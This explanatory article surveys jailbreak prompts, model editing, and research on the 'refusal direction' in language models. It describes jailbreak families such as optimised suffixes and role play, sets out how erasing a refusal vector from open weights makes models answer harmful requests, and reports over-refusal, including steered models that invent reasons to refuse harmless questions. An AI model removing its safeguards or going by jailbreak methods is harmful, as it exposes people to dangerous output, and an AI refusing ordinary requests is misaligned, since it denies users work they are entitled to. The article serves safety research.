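# Editing Language Models to Resist Jailbreaks, and the Role of Refusal Directions

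## What are jailbreaks, refusal and model editing?

Companies that release a large language model as an assistant usually train it to decline some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. This behaviour is called refusal. Refusals mostly use recognisable wording, such as an apology, a statement that the assistant cannot help, and sometimes a reason. A jailbreak prompt is an input written by a person or optimised by a program to make a safety-trained model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Model editing means changing selected weights, the stored numbers that define a model, to alter one targeted behaviour and leave other behaviour as it was. Researchers developed it to correct facts. From 2024 on, several groups applied it to jailbreaks, hoping that a small, well-chosen change to the weights would stop prompts that get past ordinary safety training.

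### How safety training produces refusal

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. This gives it little tendency to refuse requests, so developers train it to refuse afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model prompts with target responses and adjust its weights so that each word of the target becomes more probable given the prompt and the words before it. If some of the prompts are harmful and their target responses are polite refusals, the model learns to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that models often respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts when about 5% of the training examples are refusals.

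Many developers then add preference training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes the model towards the kind of response that people or another model preferred over alternatives. According to *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), the refusals in all these datasets strongly affect a model's safety behaviour. The model therefore learns to refuse from examples, and which requests it refuses depends on what those examples covered.

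### The main families of jailbreak prompt

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on harmful requests, including 32 taken or adapted from the developers' own red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weak points). Their attacks succeeded on all 32 and on over 96% of the prompts overall. Both models are long superseded, but the paper's two-part explanation is still the usual one. The first part is competing objectives. A safety-trained model has also learned to follow instructions and continue text plausibly, and a prompt can make these aims conflict with safety, so that refusing becomes the unlikely continuation. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a request may take a form that the model can read but has never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues offered these as hypotheses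 and supported them by using them to design new attacks. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the specific reasons for failure as not well enough understood.

Three families of jailbreak prompt recur in the editing literature:

- Optimised suffixes. A program searches for a string of text that makes an answer more likely when it follows the request. The best-known method is GCG. Wang, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *DELMAN*, place another method, AutoDAN, in the same family.
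- Automated rewriting. Here software rephrases the whole request in an adversarial form. PAIR is the standard example.
- Role play and fiction. The prompt asks the model to speak as a character, or presents the request as part of a story. People wrote the early ones by hand and passed them round on social media.

Role play has continued to work as a jailbreak since 2023. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites incident reports from 2025 and early 2026 in which attackers used role play or persistent reframing to get past the defences of systems such as Claude Code and GPT-4.1. Other prompts put the request into a cipher or a different language. Prompts from different families may share almost no wording, even when they carry the same request. This is a problem for any edit that has to recognise its target.

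### Inside a transformer

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A model with 7 or 8 billion weights has about 30 layers.

Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron). Attention brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP block works on each token's vector separately. Neither block replaces the vector: each adds its output to it. The running total is the residual stream. For token $i$ at layer $l$,

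$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h$ is the residual stream, $a$ the attention output and $m$ the MLP output. After the last layer, the model reads its prediction for the next token from the final vector. Because everything enters by addition, a researcher can add a vector of their own at some layer, and the layers above will process it along with the rest.

Inside an MLP block, the model multiplies the incoming vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The entries of the matrices are weights, which are the same for every prompt, and the numbers passed between the matrices are activations, which the model computes for each token. Copies of an edited model include any change to its weights, but a change to the activations needs extra code that makes it every time the model runs.

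### Editing a fact

Facts go out of date, and retraining a language model to update them is expensive. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method for correcting a single fact without retraining the model.

They first looked for where the model stores a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on a sentence such as one placing the Space Needle in Seattle. Then they added noise to the tokens of "Space Needle" and ran it again, and the model tended to lose the answer. In further noisy runs, they restored one internal activation at a time to its clean value and checked which restorations brought back "Seattle". Across 1,000 factual statements, they found a notable cluster of strong effects in the MLP blocks of the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

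ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP block, $W$, as a store that returns a value $v$ for a key $k$, so that $Wk = v$. The key is the pattern of activations that the subject's last token produces, averaged over several contexts. The value is what the block adds to the residual stream. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME searches for a new value $v_*$ that would make it predict "Paris". It then changes the matrix so that $Wk_* = v_*$, where $k_*$ is the key for the Space Needle, using a least-squares formula to disturb the values of other keys as little as possible. The change is a rank-one edit, built from one input pattern and one output direction.

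ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the idea to thousands of facts at once with MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights). *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes both methods with a single objective. They differ in that ROME requires the new key to return exactly the new value, while MEMIT minimizes the total error over the whole batch.

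An edit has to pass three tests. Suppose we edit a model to say that Michael Jordan plays baseball. When it completes the edited sentence, it should now rate "baseball" as more likely than "basketball". It should do the same when the sentence is paraphrased, which shows that the edit generalises. It should also still say that Magic Johnson played basketball, which shows that the edit is specific. A method can do perfectly on one test and badly on another. When Meng, Bau and colleagues inserted false facts into GPT-J by ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer, the model rated the new answer as more likely in 100% of cases, but it rated the true answer about neighbouring subjects as more likely in only 10.3%, down from 83.0% before the edit. ROME scored 99.9% on the edited statement, 99.1% on paraphrases and 78.9% on neighbouring subjects.

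Editing becomes harder as the number of facts grows. After inserting 10,000 false facts into GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9%, 88.6% and 73.7% on the same three tests, while ROME, which inserted them one at a time, scored about 50% on each. MEMIT's advantage depends partly on making all the edits at once. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to the same model one fact at a time and found that performance on neighbouring facts declined steadily.

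The MEMIT experiments also measured fluency, since an edited model may produce "baseball baseball baseball" and still pass a crude test. Measuring fluency matters more when the edit targets refusal, because a model that only repeats itself also gives no harmful answers.

### Why a behaviour is harder to edit than a fact

ROME and MEMIT need a subject, such as the Space Needle. A question about the Space Needle nearly always contains those words, and the last of their tokens supplies the key. Harmful requests have no such fixed phrase, and the harm often lies in the combined meaning of several sentences. For the test set in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gathered 540 harmful questions and 48 attack templates, which allow 25,920 combinations even without rephrased questions or new templates. They left ROME and MEMIT out of their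 comparison because both methods require an explicit entity.

Editing methods can use something else in place of the subject. *CounterMoral* (2026) applied ROME to moral judgements in GPT-2 XL and took the last token of the phrase describing the action as the key. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used a whole scenario as the subject and the model's behaviour as the object. DELMAN, a defence against jailbreaks, uses the alarming word in the request. Each choice gives the editor something to locate, but a jailbreak prompt can leave out the chosen word or surround it with so much other text that the activations at that token no longer resemble the key.

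Specificity also has a wider scope for refusal than for a fact, where it concerns a handful of neighbouring subjects. For refusal, it concerns every harmless request the model might receive, including those that use the same words as harmful ones.

It is also unclear whether a given behaviour is localised enough to edit at all. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama-3.1-8B score business proposals as a particular expert would. They used AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT designed to reduce interference between edits. Exact agreement with the experts rose from 17.9% to 27.9%. When they asked whether such behaviour is localised and stable enough to edit, their answer was "often no, or only partially so". But expert judgement of a business plan is a very diffuse target. Refusal looks more promising because researchers have found a refusal direction,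 a direction in activation space whose strength affects how likely the model is to refuse.

### Three kinds of intervention

A language model might refuse a plain request for instructions on breaking into a neighbour's house, but supply them when the request is part of a short story about burglars. Someone who wants the model to refuse both versions has three broad options.

In direct editing, developers calculate a weight change and apply it without training the weights. For example, they might take the activations that a phrase about breaking into a house produces at one MLP block as the key, find a value that makes a refusal likely, and change the block's weight matrix so that this key returns that value. If the same key also occurs when a novelist asks for a burglary scene or a tenant asks how burglars get in, the model will refuse them too, unless the calculation includes a term to prevent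 this.

Layer-restricted fine-tuning makes the change by training only one or a few layers and freezing all the other weights. Researchers pair the story version of the request with a refusal as the target response, and gradient descent adjusts the unfrozen weights until the refusal becomes probable. They don't have to specify a subject or a key, but they also don't choose what the trained layers will react to, which could be the burglary, the fictional frame, or merely the length of the prompt. In the DELMAN paper, Wang and colleagues call this approach indirect editing and criticise it as imprecise.

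Activation steering leaves the weights alone. While the model processes the story, extra code adds a multiple of a chosen vector to the activations at some layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the original activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. If $v$ is the refusal direction, a positive $\alpha$ makes refusal more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Once the code stops running, the model behaves as it did originally and is again vulnerable to jailbreaks like the burglar story.

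All of these tools can be used to make a model's behavior more harmful or less harmful. Huang, Tan and colleagues used model editing to do both, and anyone with a copy of the weights can do the same.

### Measuring success

The attack success rate is the share of attempted jailbreaks that a judge, usually another model, counts as producing harmful content. DELMAN's experiments used a classifier from the HarmBench test suite, while Nguyen and colleagues used LlamaGuard-3-8B. The different judges alone could make a 10% rate in one paper mean something different from 10% in the other, and the papers also used different prompts and attacks.

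A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, often those that resemble harmful ones. Chat models of 2023 were notorious for it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes models, especially Llama 2's chat versions, that declined innocent questions over a single word such as "kill". *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the examples "inject", "drop" and "execute", which sound dangerous in a safety dataset but are everyday terms in database work. The stock phrasing of refusals also contributes. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that training on the reasons for declining, without the boilerplate statement, reduced false refusals with little loss of safety.

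Nguyen and colleagues report both measures for the same models, and their figures for Gemma-2-9B, a 2024 model from Google, show how much the two measures can diverge. The harmful prompts come from StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and the harmless ones are 250 XSTest prompts that resemble harmful requests.

| Gemma-2-9B after | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Over-refusal, XSTest |
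|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 72.1% | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Fine-tuning with written-out reasoning | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Preference optimisation (ORPO) | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |

Preference optimisation prevents far more attacks than fine-tuning with reasoning, but it leaves the model refusing nearly a third of the harmless prompts. The model fine-tuned with reasoning refuses almost none of them, though well over a third of the WildJailbreak attacks still succeed against it. A paper that reported only attack success or only refusals of harmless prompts could therefore make either method look better.

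These are results of training, but an edit can go wrong in the same way. After Wang, Zhang and colleagues edited Mistral-7B-v0.1 to resist attacks, they asked it which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court. The edited model usually apologised and replied that it had no opinions or biases.

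## How was a single refusal direction found, and what does it show?

The refusal direction came out of research on activation steering, most of it from 2023. By the end of that year, several groups had changed the topic, mood or attitude of a model's output by adding a vector to its residual stream, and two of them had tried this on refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identified a single refusal vector in each of 13 open chat models. Adding the vector made the model refuse harmless requests, and erasing it stopped the model from refusing harmful ones.

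### Steering models before 2024

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made a steering vector from only two prompts by subtracting a model's activations on the word "Hate" from its activations on the word "Love". They then added the vector to the model's activations while it processed other text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the model continued with an insult when unsteered, but with the vector it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A vector made from the word "weddings" increased the share of GPT-2 XL's completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90% at the best layer.

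A vector from a single pair also contains any other differences between the two prompts. Averaging over many examples reduces this noise. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) used averages over true and false statements to find directions for truth, and *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) steered models with the average activation on a target dataset minus the average on a sample of training data.

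*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) set out a general approach of finding a vector that corresponds to a concept and then using it to control the model. A 2025 survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, still divides the field into these two steps.

In one experiment, Zou and colleagues studied harmfulness in Vicuna-13B, an open chat model from 2023. They paired 64 harmful instructions with 64 harmless ones, took the difference in activations for each pair, and extracted the main axis along which these differences varied. The resulting vector separated new harmful and harmless instructions with over 90% accuracy. They then used it to steer the model on 500 other instructions, half of them harmful. When the harmful instructions included a suffix optimised to jailbreak the model, Vicuna refused only 16% of them, and adding the vector raised this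 to 81%. But with no jailbreak involved, the vector also lowered the share of harmless instructions the model followed from 94% to 86%.

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) computed vectors for refusal and six other behaviours. For refusal, they used multiple-choice questions in which one answer refuses and the other complies. They ran the model on every question twice, once with each answer letter at the end, and averaged the differences in activations at that letter to get the vector. The two versions of a prompt differ in a single token, so most of the activity unrelated to refusal cancels out. Llama 2 13B Chat gave the refusing answers an average probability of 0.78, which rose to 0.86 when they added the vector and fell to 0.56 when they subtracted it.

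Choosing between A and B is very different from writing an answer, though. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, an April 2024 preview of their paper, Arditi's group noted that Panickssery and colleagues' vector did not stop the model from refusing when it had to write freely. Zou and colleagues did not report trying to stop refusal by removing their harmfulness vector. So the earlier work had shown how to make a model refuse more, but it had not identified anything that refusal depended on.

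### From a circuit to a bottleneck

Arditi's group first looked for a refusal circuit, the particular neurons and attention heads that together produce a refusal. They found its rough outline but learned little from it. They then turned from the model's components to its features, the properties it represents in the residual stream, and guessed that refusal passes through a bottleneck.

On this hypothesis, requests for malware, a phishing email or help with harassing someone all produce the same intermediate feature in the model, and that feature causes it to refuse. Erasing the feature should therefore stop the model from refusing any of these requests, and adding it should make the model refuse even harmless ones. If the model instead handled each kind of harm separately, it should still refuse most harmful requests after one feature was erased.

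### The difference-in-means

To find a candidate for this feature, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones. The harmful requests came from public test collections such as AdvBench, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Write $h_i^{(l)}(t)$ for the residual stream at layer $l$ and token position $i$ when the model processes request $t$. The difference-in-means is the average over the harmful requests minus the average over the harmless ones:

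$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{harmful}} h_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{harmless}} h_i^{(l)}(t)$$

Harmful requests cover different subjects, such as malware and fraud, so averaging their activations tends to shrink the parts specific to any one subject. Subtracting the average for harmless requests then leaves the features that most harmful requests share and most harmless requests lack.

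The researchers took the activations from the tokens that follow the request. A chat model receives every request inside a fixed template, which ends with a few tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. These tokens are the same for every request, so any difference in their activations must come from the request itself. By that point, the model has processed the whole request and is about to begin its answer.

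Suppose that an activation had two numbers instead of several thousand. If harmful requests average (4, 1) and harmless requests average (1, 1), then

$$r = (4, 1) - (1, 1) = (3, 0)$$

The averages differ only in the first number, by 3, so the vector points along the first axis and has length 3.

If a harmless request has the activation (1, 2), adding the vector changes it to (4, 2). The first number now matches that of the average harmful request, and the second, which might reflect the language or the subject, is unchanged.

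Erasing the direction means removing an activation's entire component along it. A harmful request at (5, 2) and a harmless one at (1, 2) both become (0, 2), so this feature no longer distinguishes them for the later layers. Subtracting the vector once would have a weaker effect, moving (5, 2) only to (2, 2), which is still on the harmful side of the average harmless request.

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that adding a fixed vector takes no account of how much of the behaviour is already present. A borderline request at (3, 2) would move to (6, 2), well beyond the average harmful request, while the plainly harmless one moves only to (4, 2). Adding the same vector can therefore leave two prompts with very different amounts of the feature.

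In a real model, the vector almost never lines up with one axis. It consists of thousands of numbers, and no single neuron needs to correspond to it.

### Choosing one vector out of many

The subtraction gives a vector for each layer and token position. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers, and its template puts five tokens after the request, so it has 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues chose among them using another 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They measured how likely the model was to begin its answer with a word typical of refusals, such as the "I" of "I cannot", because generating and judging full answers for every candidate would have been slow.

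The researchers looked for the candidate direction whose erasure most reduced refusal of the harmful requests. Adding it also had to push the model towards refusing the harmless ones, and erasing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged. Without this last condition, the search might pick a direction that stops refusal only because erasing it damages the model in general.

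They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, because a vector that close to the output may do little more than make a particular next word likely. Erasing it could suppress the usual opening of a refusal without changing what led to the refusal. For Llama-3 8B, they selected a vector from layer 12, well before the layers that determine the wording. Each model has its own vector because the activations of different models do not share a coordinate system.

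The search chose whichever of 160 candidates worked best on 32 prompts of each kind, so the chosen vector could have done well partly by luck. The main tests therefore used different requests from those used to compute or choose the vector.

### Erasing and adding the direction

The 13 models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), all released in 2023 or early 2024, and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights.

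For the erasure test, Arditi and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set covering ten categories, including fraud, malware, harassment and physical harm. They erased the direction throughout the model as it read each request and wrote its answer. They then scored each answer on whether it contained a stock refusal phrase, such as an apology, and on whether Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, labeled it safe or unsafe. The second score is needed because an answer without a refusal phrase may still contain nothing harmful.

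Erasing the direction sharply reduced refusal in all the models, and they gave unsafe answers instead. Llama-3 8B went from refusing 95 of the 100 requests to refusing one. The requests covered ten categories, so a vector that represented only one of them, such as malware, would have left most refusals in the other nine in place.

For the opposite test, they took 100 harmless requests from Alpaca and added the vector only at the layer it came from. The models began to refuse. The preview gives two examples from Gemma 7B, a 2024 model from Google. Asked for five books about machine learning, it replied that listing them would be unethical and potentially harmful. Asked why gamification is important in education, it replied that gamification can be addictive and has no place there. Each refusal included an invented reason that fit the request. The vector seems to determine whether the model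 refuses, while the rest of the network adapts the refusal to the request.

This is a problem for using the direction as a defence. If a developer added the vector to every prompt, the model would refuse more jailbreaks, but also more harmless requests, such as those for reading lists. Zou and colleagues had found a mild form of the same problem with Vicuna. They partly avoided it with a conditional rule that pushed each activation further towards whichever side, harmful or harmless, it was already on. With this rule, Vicuna refused 83% of harmful instructions that carried an optimised suffix and followed 88% of plain harmless ones.

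### Is the direction "necessary and sufficient"?

The preview also shows that harmful and harmless requests separate along a single axis in the middle and later layers of Gemma 7B. This alone is weak evidence about what causes refusal. A model's activations also differ between French and English prompts, or between long and short ones, and nobody would conclude from this that language or length causes refusal. To show that the model uses a feature, researchers have to change that feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

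The main reason to think the direction is a cause of refusal is that removing it makes the model answer requests it normally refuses, and adding it makes the model refuse requests it normally answers. Either result alone could be due to damage. Removing the vector might break something refusal depends on, such as the ability to follow the request, and adding a large vector might disturb the model so much that it falls back on a stock apology. But it is hard to see how damage alone could produce both effects with the same vector.

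It is tempting to sum up the two results by calling the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal. Both words need care.

"Necessary" here means that these models almost stopped refusing these requests without the direction. Refusal may also depend on other vectors whose removal would have the same effect. Other directions can certainly influence whether a model refuses. When Zou and colleagues added a happiness vector to Llama-2-Chat 13B, the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 100%. The experiment doesn't show whether that vector weakened the refusal direction later in the computation or bypassed it. Later papers have challenged the idea of a single direction more directly. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, and *Minionese* (2026) summarises work that finds whole families of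 refusal directions.

"Sufficient" means that adding the vector was enough to make an otherwise intact model refuse. The later layers still had to turn it into an apology and a reason, so the vector is more like a switch than a complete mechanism. Zou and colleagues had proposed a stricter test, modelled on rescue experiments in genetics, in which researchers remove the concept completely, restore only the activity under study, and see whether the behaviour returns. Adding a vector to an intact model is a weaker test because anything else that refusal requires is already there.

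### What erasing the direction costs

Arditi and colleagues also showed that anyone with a copy of an open model can make the erasure permanent by changing the model's weights. They ran their tests of general ability on these altered models.

Most models scored about as well after the intervention as before on standard tests of knowledge, science questions and school mathematics. Llama-3 70B, for instance, scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 79.9% originally. A model that had stopped refusing because it could no longer understand its prompts would have scored far worse. The results therefore support the argument that the direction causes refusal, and they show that removing it does little harm to most models' other abilities.

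TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids repeating common misconceptions, was the exception. Scores fell on all 13 models, including a drop from 61.8% to 59.5% in Llama-3 70B. The falls are small but too consistent to put down to chance. Arditi and colleagues point out that some of the questions involve misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects that models are trained to refuse. If a model gets such a question right partly by declining to accept the premise, losing the ability to refuse could make some of its answers wrong even though it knows as much as before. The vector may also represent a more general caution, including a reluctance to endorse doubtful claims. By the standard researchers apply to factual edits, the erasure is therefore quite specific but not perfectly so.

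### What the vector might represent

The name "refusal direction" describes how the vector affects the model's behaviour. Arditi and colleagues do not claim to know what the vector represents. They suggest that it could represent harm or danger instead of refusal, or something that matches no human concept.

Their method could hardly distinguish a vector for "this request is harmful" from a vector for "decline this request". The models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so the subtraction would capture both. Panickssery and colleagues' multiple-choice pairs come closer to isolating refusal, because the question stays the same and only the answer changes. Jailbreaks can also help distinguish harmfulness from refusal. Zou and colleagues' harmfulness vector still classified instructions with over 90% accuracy when the prompt contained a jailbreak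 that made Vicuna comply, so it evidently tracked harm rather than the model's response.

Arditi and colleagues also measured how strongly a chat model's refusal direction appeared in the activations of its base model, which had been through pretraining but not safety training. Harmful requests already stood out from harmless ones on this measure. This suggests that safety training built on something already in the base model. Pretraining may have produced a feature close to harmfulness, which safety training then connected to refusal. That would also help explain why researchers looking for a refusal circuit had found so little, since there may have been few new components to find.

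Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their extraction method is heuristic. They chose the template tokens, scoring rules and excluded layers because these worked, and a different method might give a cleaner vector. They claim to prove that such a direction exists, not that their method is the best way to find it. They also caution that the result may not hold for untested models, particularly larger and proprietary ones.

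In the preview, the group acknowledged that it did not fully understand how a model computes the direction from the text of a harmful request, or how later layers turn it into a written refusal. This is the most important gap for model editing, because a jailbreak prompt could interfere at either stage. If the prompt prevents the direction from forming, an edit that makes later layers respond more strongly to it may have little effect. Producing more of the direction may not help if it already forms normally and a later step overrides it. Arditi and colleagues studied one such case, an optimised suffix, by measuring its effect on the direction inside a model.

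## Is refusal one direction or several?

If a single direction controls refusal, different search methods should find roughly the same vector, whatever the language of the request or the model's reason for refusing it. Erasing that vector should also leave the model unable to refuse. Since 2024, researchers have tested these predictions on open models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. They have found many vectors that control refusal, some nearly unrelated to each other, but adding different ones often has much the same effect.

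These papers compare vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and -1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, (3, 0) and (3, 4) have a similarity of 0.6. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random vectors almost always have a similarity close to 0, so a similarity of 0.6 between two refusal vectors would mean that they have a lot in common.

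### Searching by effect

The difference-in-means looks for what harmful requests have in common and only afterwards checks whether it affects refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for the effect itself. They froze the model, started from a random vector and used gradient descent to adjust the vector towards three goals:

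- adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests
- erasing it makes the model answer harmful ones
- erasing it leaves the answers to harmless requests unchanged.

They tried this on seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, all released in 2024. Erasing the resulting vectors removed refusal about as well as erasing the difference-in-means, and did less damage. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1% unmodified, 52.8% with the difference-in-means erased and 56.7% with the new vector erased. Averaged over the models, the drop in score was 40% smaller with the new vectors. So some of the drop that earlier work found on this test came from other things mixed into the difference-in-means, not from the loss of refusal.

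### Concept cones

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for several vectors at once, all at right angles to one another, and required every mixture of them to control refusal too. They call the set of mixtures a concept cone. For $N$ basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$, it is

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \left\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\right\} \setminus \{0\}$$

With the basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone contains (1, 1) and (3, 1) but not (1, -1). A negative coefficient would subtract one of the refusal vectors, which should make refusal less likely.

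To test a cone, they drew 256 directions from it and erased each in turn. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model, although more of the sampled directions had little effect as the number of dimensions grew. In larger Qwen 2.5 models, more of the directions stayed effective as dimensions were added, possibly because the residual streams are wider (5,120 numbers per token in the 14-billion-weight model and 1,536 in the smallest). Adding directions worked more reliably than erasing them, and in the Qwen models, adding nearly any direction from even the largest cones made the model refuse.

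This rules out the literal claim that only one direction controls refusal, but it is weaker evidence that refusal has several mechanisms. Suppose the later layers respond to a single direction, (1, 1). Adding either (1, 0) or (0, 1) moves an activation partly along that direction, even though the two vectors are at right angles. A single mechanism could therefore produce a whole cone of vectors that induce refusal. Erasing a vector is a stricter test, because erasing (1, 0) leaves the half of the signal that lies along (0, 1), but losing the other half might be enough to stop a refusal.

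### Directions at right angles can interact

If two directions are at right angles, erasing one leaves the other unchanged at that layer but may change it in later layers. Suppose a harmful request has the activation (3, 2), and the next layer adds the first number to the second, giving (3, 5). If we erase the first direction beforehand, the activation becomes (0, 2). The next layer then adds 0, so the second number stays at 2 instead of rising to 5.

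Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in practice. They found a refusal vector at right angles to the difference-in-means, and erasing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if, at every layer $l$ under study,

$$\cos\!\left(h^{(l)}, \lambda\right) = \cos\!\left(h^{(l)}_{-\mu}, \lambda\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\!\left(h^{(l)}, \mu\right) = \cos\!\left(h^{(l)}_{-\lambda}, \mu\right)$$

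where $h^{(l)}$ is the residual stream in a normal run and $h^{(l)}_{-\mu}$ is the residual stream when the researcher erases $\mu$ throughout. In words, erasing either direction must not change how strongly the other appears.

A search that also aimed for independence still found several refusal directions that were almost independent of the difference-in-means direction and of one another. Each new direction had less effect than the last, but all had more effect than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing more of them together removed more refusals, and erasing four removed more than erasing the difference-in-means direction. Erasing several difference-in-means vectors from different layers did not produce a similar gain. This is the best evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism, because if the independent directions all acted on the same mechanism, erasing a second or third should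 have added little.

A gradient search can also find vectors that work when a researcher manipulates them directly but that no prompt affects. To check whether prompts could affect one of the independent directions, the group optimised suffixes to suppress it and elicit an answer. The suffixes greatly reduced that direction and jailbroke the model 36% of the time. Prompts can evidently affect the direction, although the suffixes may have worked partly by other means.

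The group made the search's target answers and refusals by erasing or adding the difference-in-means, so it was looking for other ways to get the same outputs. It could easily have missed mechanisms that lead to a different kind of refusal.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also uses difference-in-means, but computes a separate vector for each of 11 categories of refusal. Seven concern safety or content policy: two sets of generally unsafe requests, hate speech, help with crime, inappropriate topics, professional advice, and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The other four are requests that treat the model as a person, require abilities it lacks, leave out necessary information, or are too indeterminate to answer. The researchers computed each vector from 32 requests that a model should decline and 32 harmless ones. They tested Gemma-2-9B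 and Llama-3-8B, both from 2024, and the older Qwen-7B-Chat.

Repeating the calculation in Gemma with different prompts from the same category produced vectors with an average similarity of at least 0.95. Between categories, the similarity ranged from -0.06, for dangerous-sounding prompts and incomplete requests, to 0.92, for hate speech and help with crime. The paper gives 0.4 to 0.6 as the typical range, but nearly half of the category pairs were above 0.6. The vectors formed two clusters, one containing the seven safety and policy categories and the other containing the remaining four.

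The paper treats these similarities as low, but most are far higher than those between unrelated vectors. They may be somewhat inflated, though, because the harmless prompts subtracted to compute 10 of the 11 vectors come from the same pool.

The vectors are unlikely to differ only because their prompts are about different subjects, since each category covers many subjects. As a further control, the researchers rewrote the prompts behind a vector to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal. After they turned unsafe requests into requests beyond the model's abilities, the new vector raised the number of Gemma's refusals that cited its limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two of the six rewritings had no such effect, so the control only partly separates the subject of a prompt from the reason for refusal.

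### The same effect in different words

The researchers next added each vector to the models. They tested 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, selected so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. At the highest strength, all 11 vectors made Gemma refuse at least 88% of each group. The researchers conclude that the vectors act as "a shared one-dimensional control knob".

At that strength, the agreement is not very informative, since any vector that makes a model refuse everything will produce the same two numbers. The paper's results for Gemma at lower strengths tell us more:

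| Strength | Crime vector: harmful refused | Crime vector: harmless refused | Incomplete-request vector: harmful refused | Incomplete-request vector: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 98% | 66% | 92% | 38% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 47% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 88% |

Both vectors generally make the models refuse more harmful prompts but also more harmless ones, at different rates. When Gemma refused 98% of harmful prompts, it also refused 66% of harmless ones with the crime vector and 88% with the incomplete-request vector. However, at a strength of 10, both vectors gave about 95% refusal and 20% over-refusal, well below the unmodified model's 50%. The paper does not explain why adding a refusal vector would reduce over-refusal, so this result needs checking before anyone relies on it. Qwen was an exception with the incomplete-request vector, which left its rates almost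 unchanged at 50% and 47%.

The wording of the refusals differed much more. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered with the vector for requests that treat the model as a person replied that it was an AI and could not steal. With the incomplete-request vector, it replied that it did not understand and needed more context. Gemma cited its limitations in every sampled refusal under the unsupported-request vector, and safety or ethics in every one under the professional-advice vector. Llama's wording followed the vectors less closely.

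### What remains after erasing a vector

Erasing a vector derived from safety refusals stopped Gemma from refusing any of the test requests for hate speech, inappropriate content or help with crime. Gemma still refused 34% to 45% of the requests in each of the four non-safety categories. One direction therefore doesn't explain every kind of refusal, but it comes close to explaining refusals of the harmful requests that Arditi and colleagues studied, which are also the ones that matter for jailbreaks.

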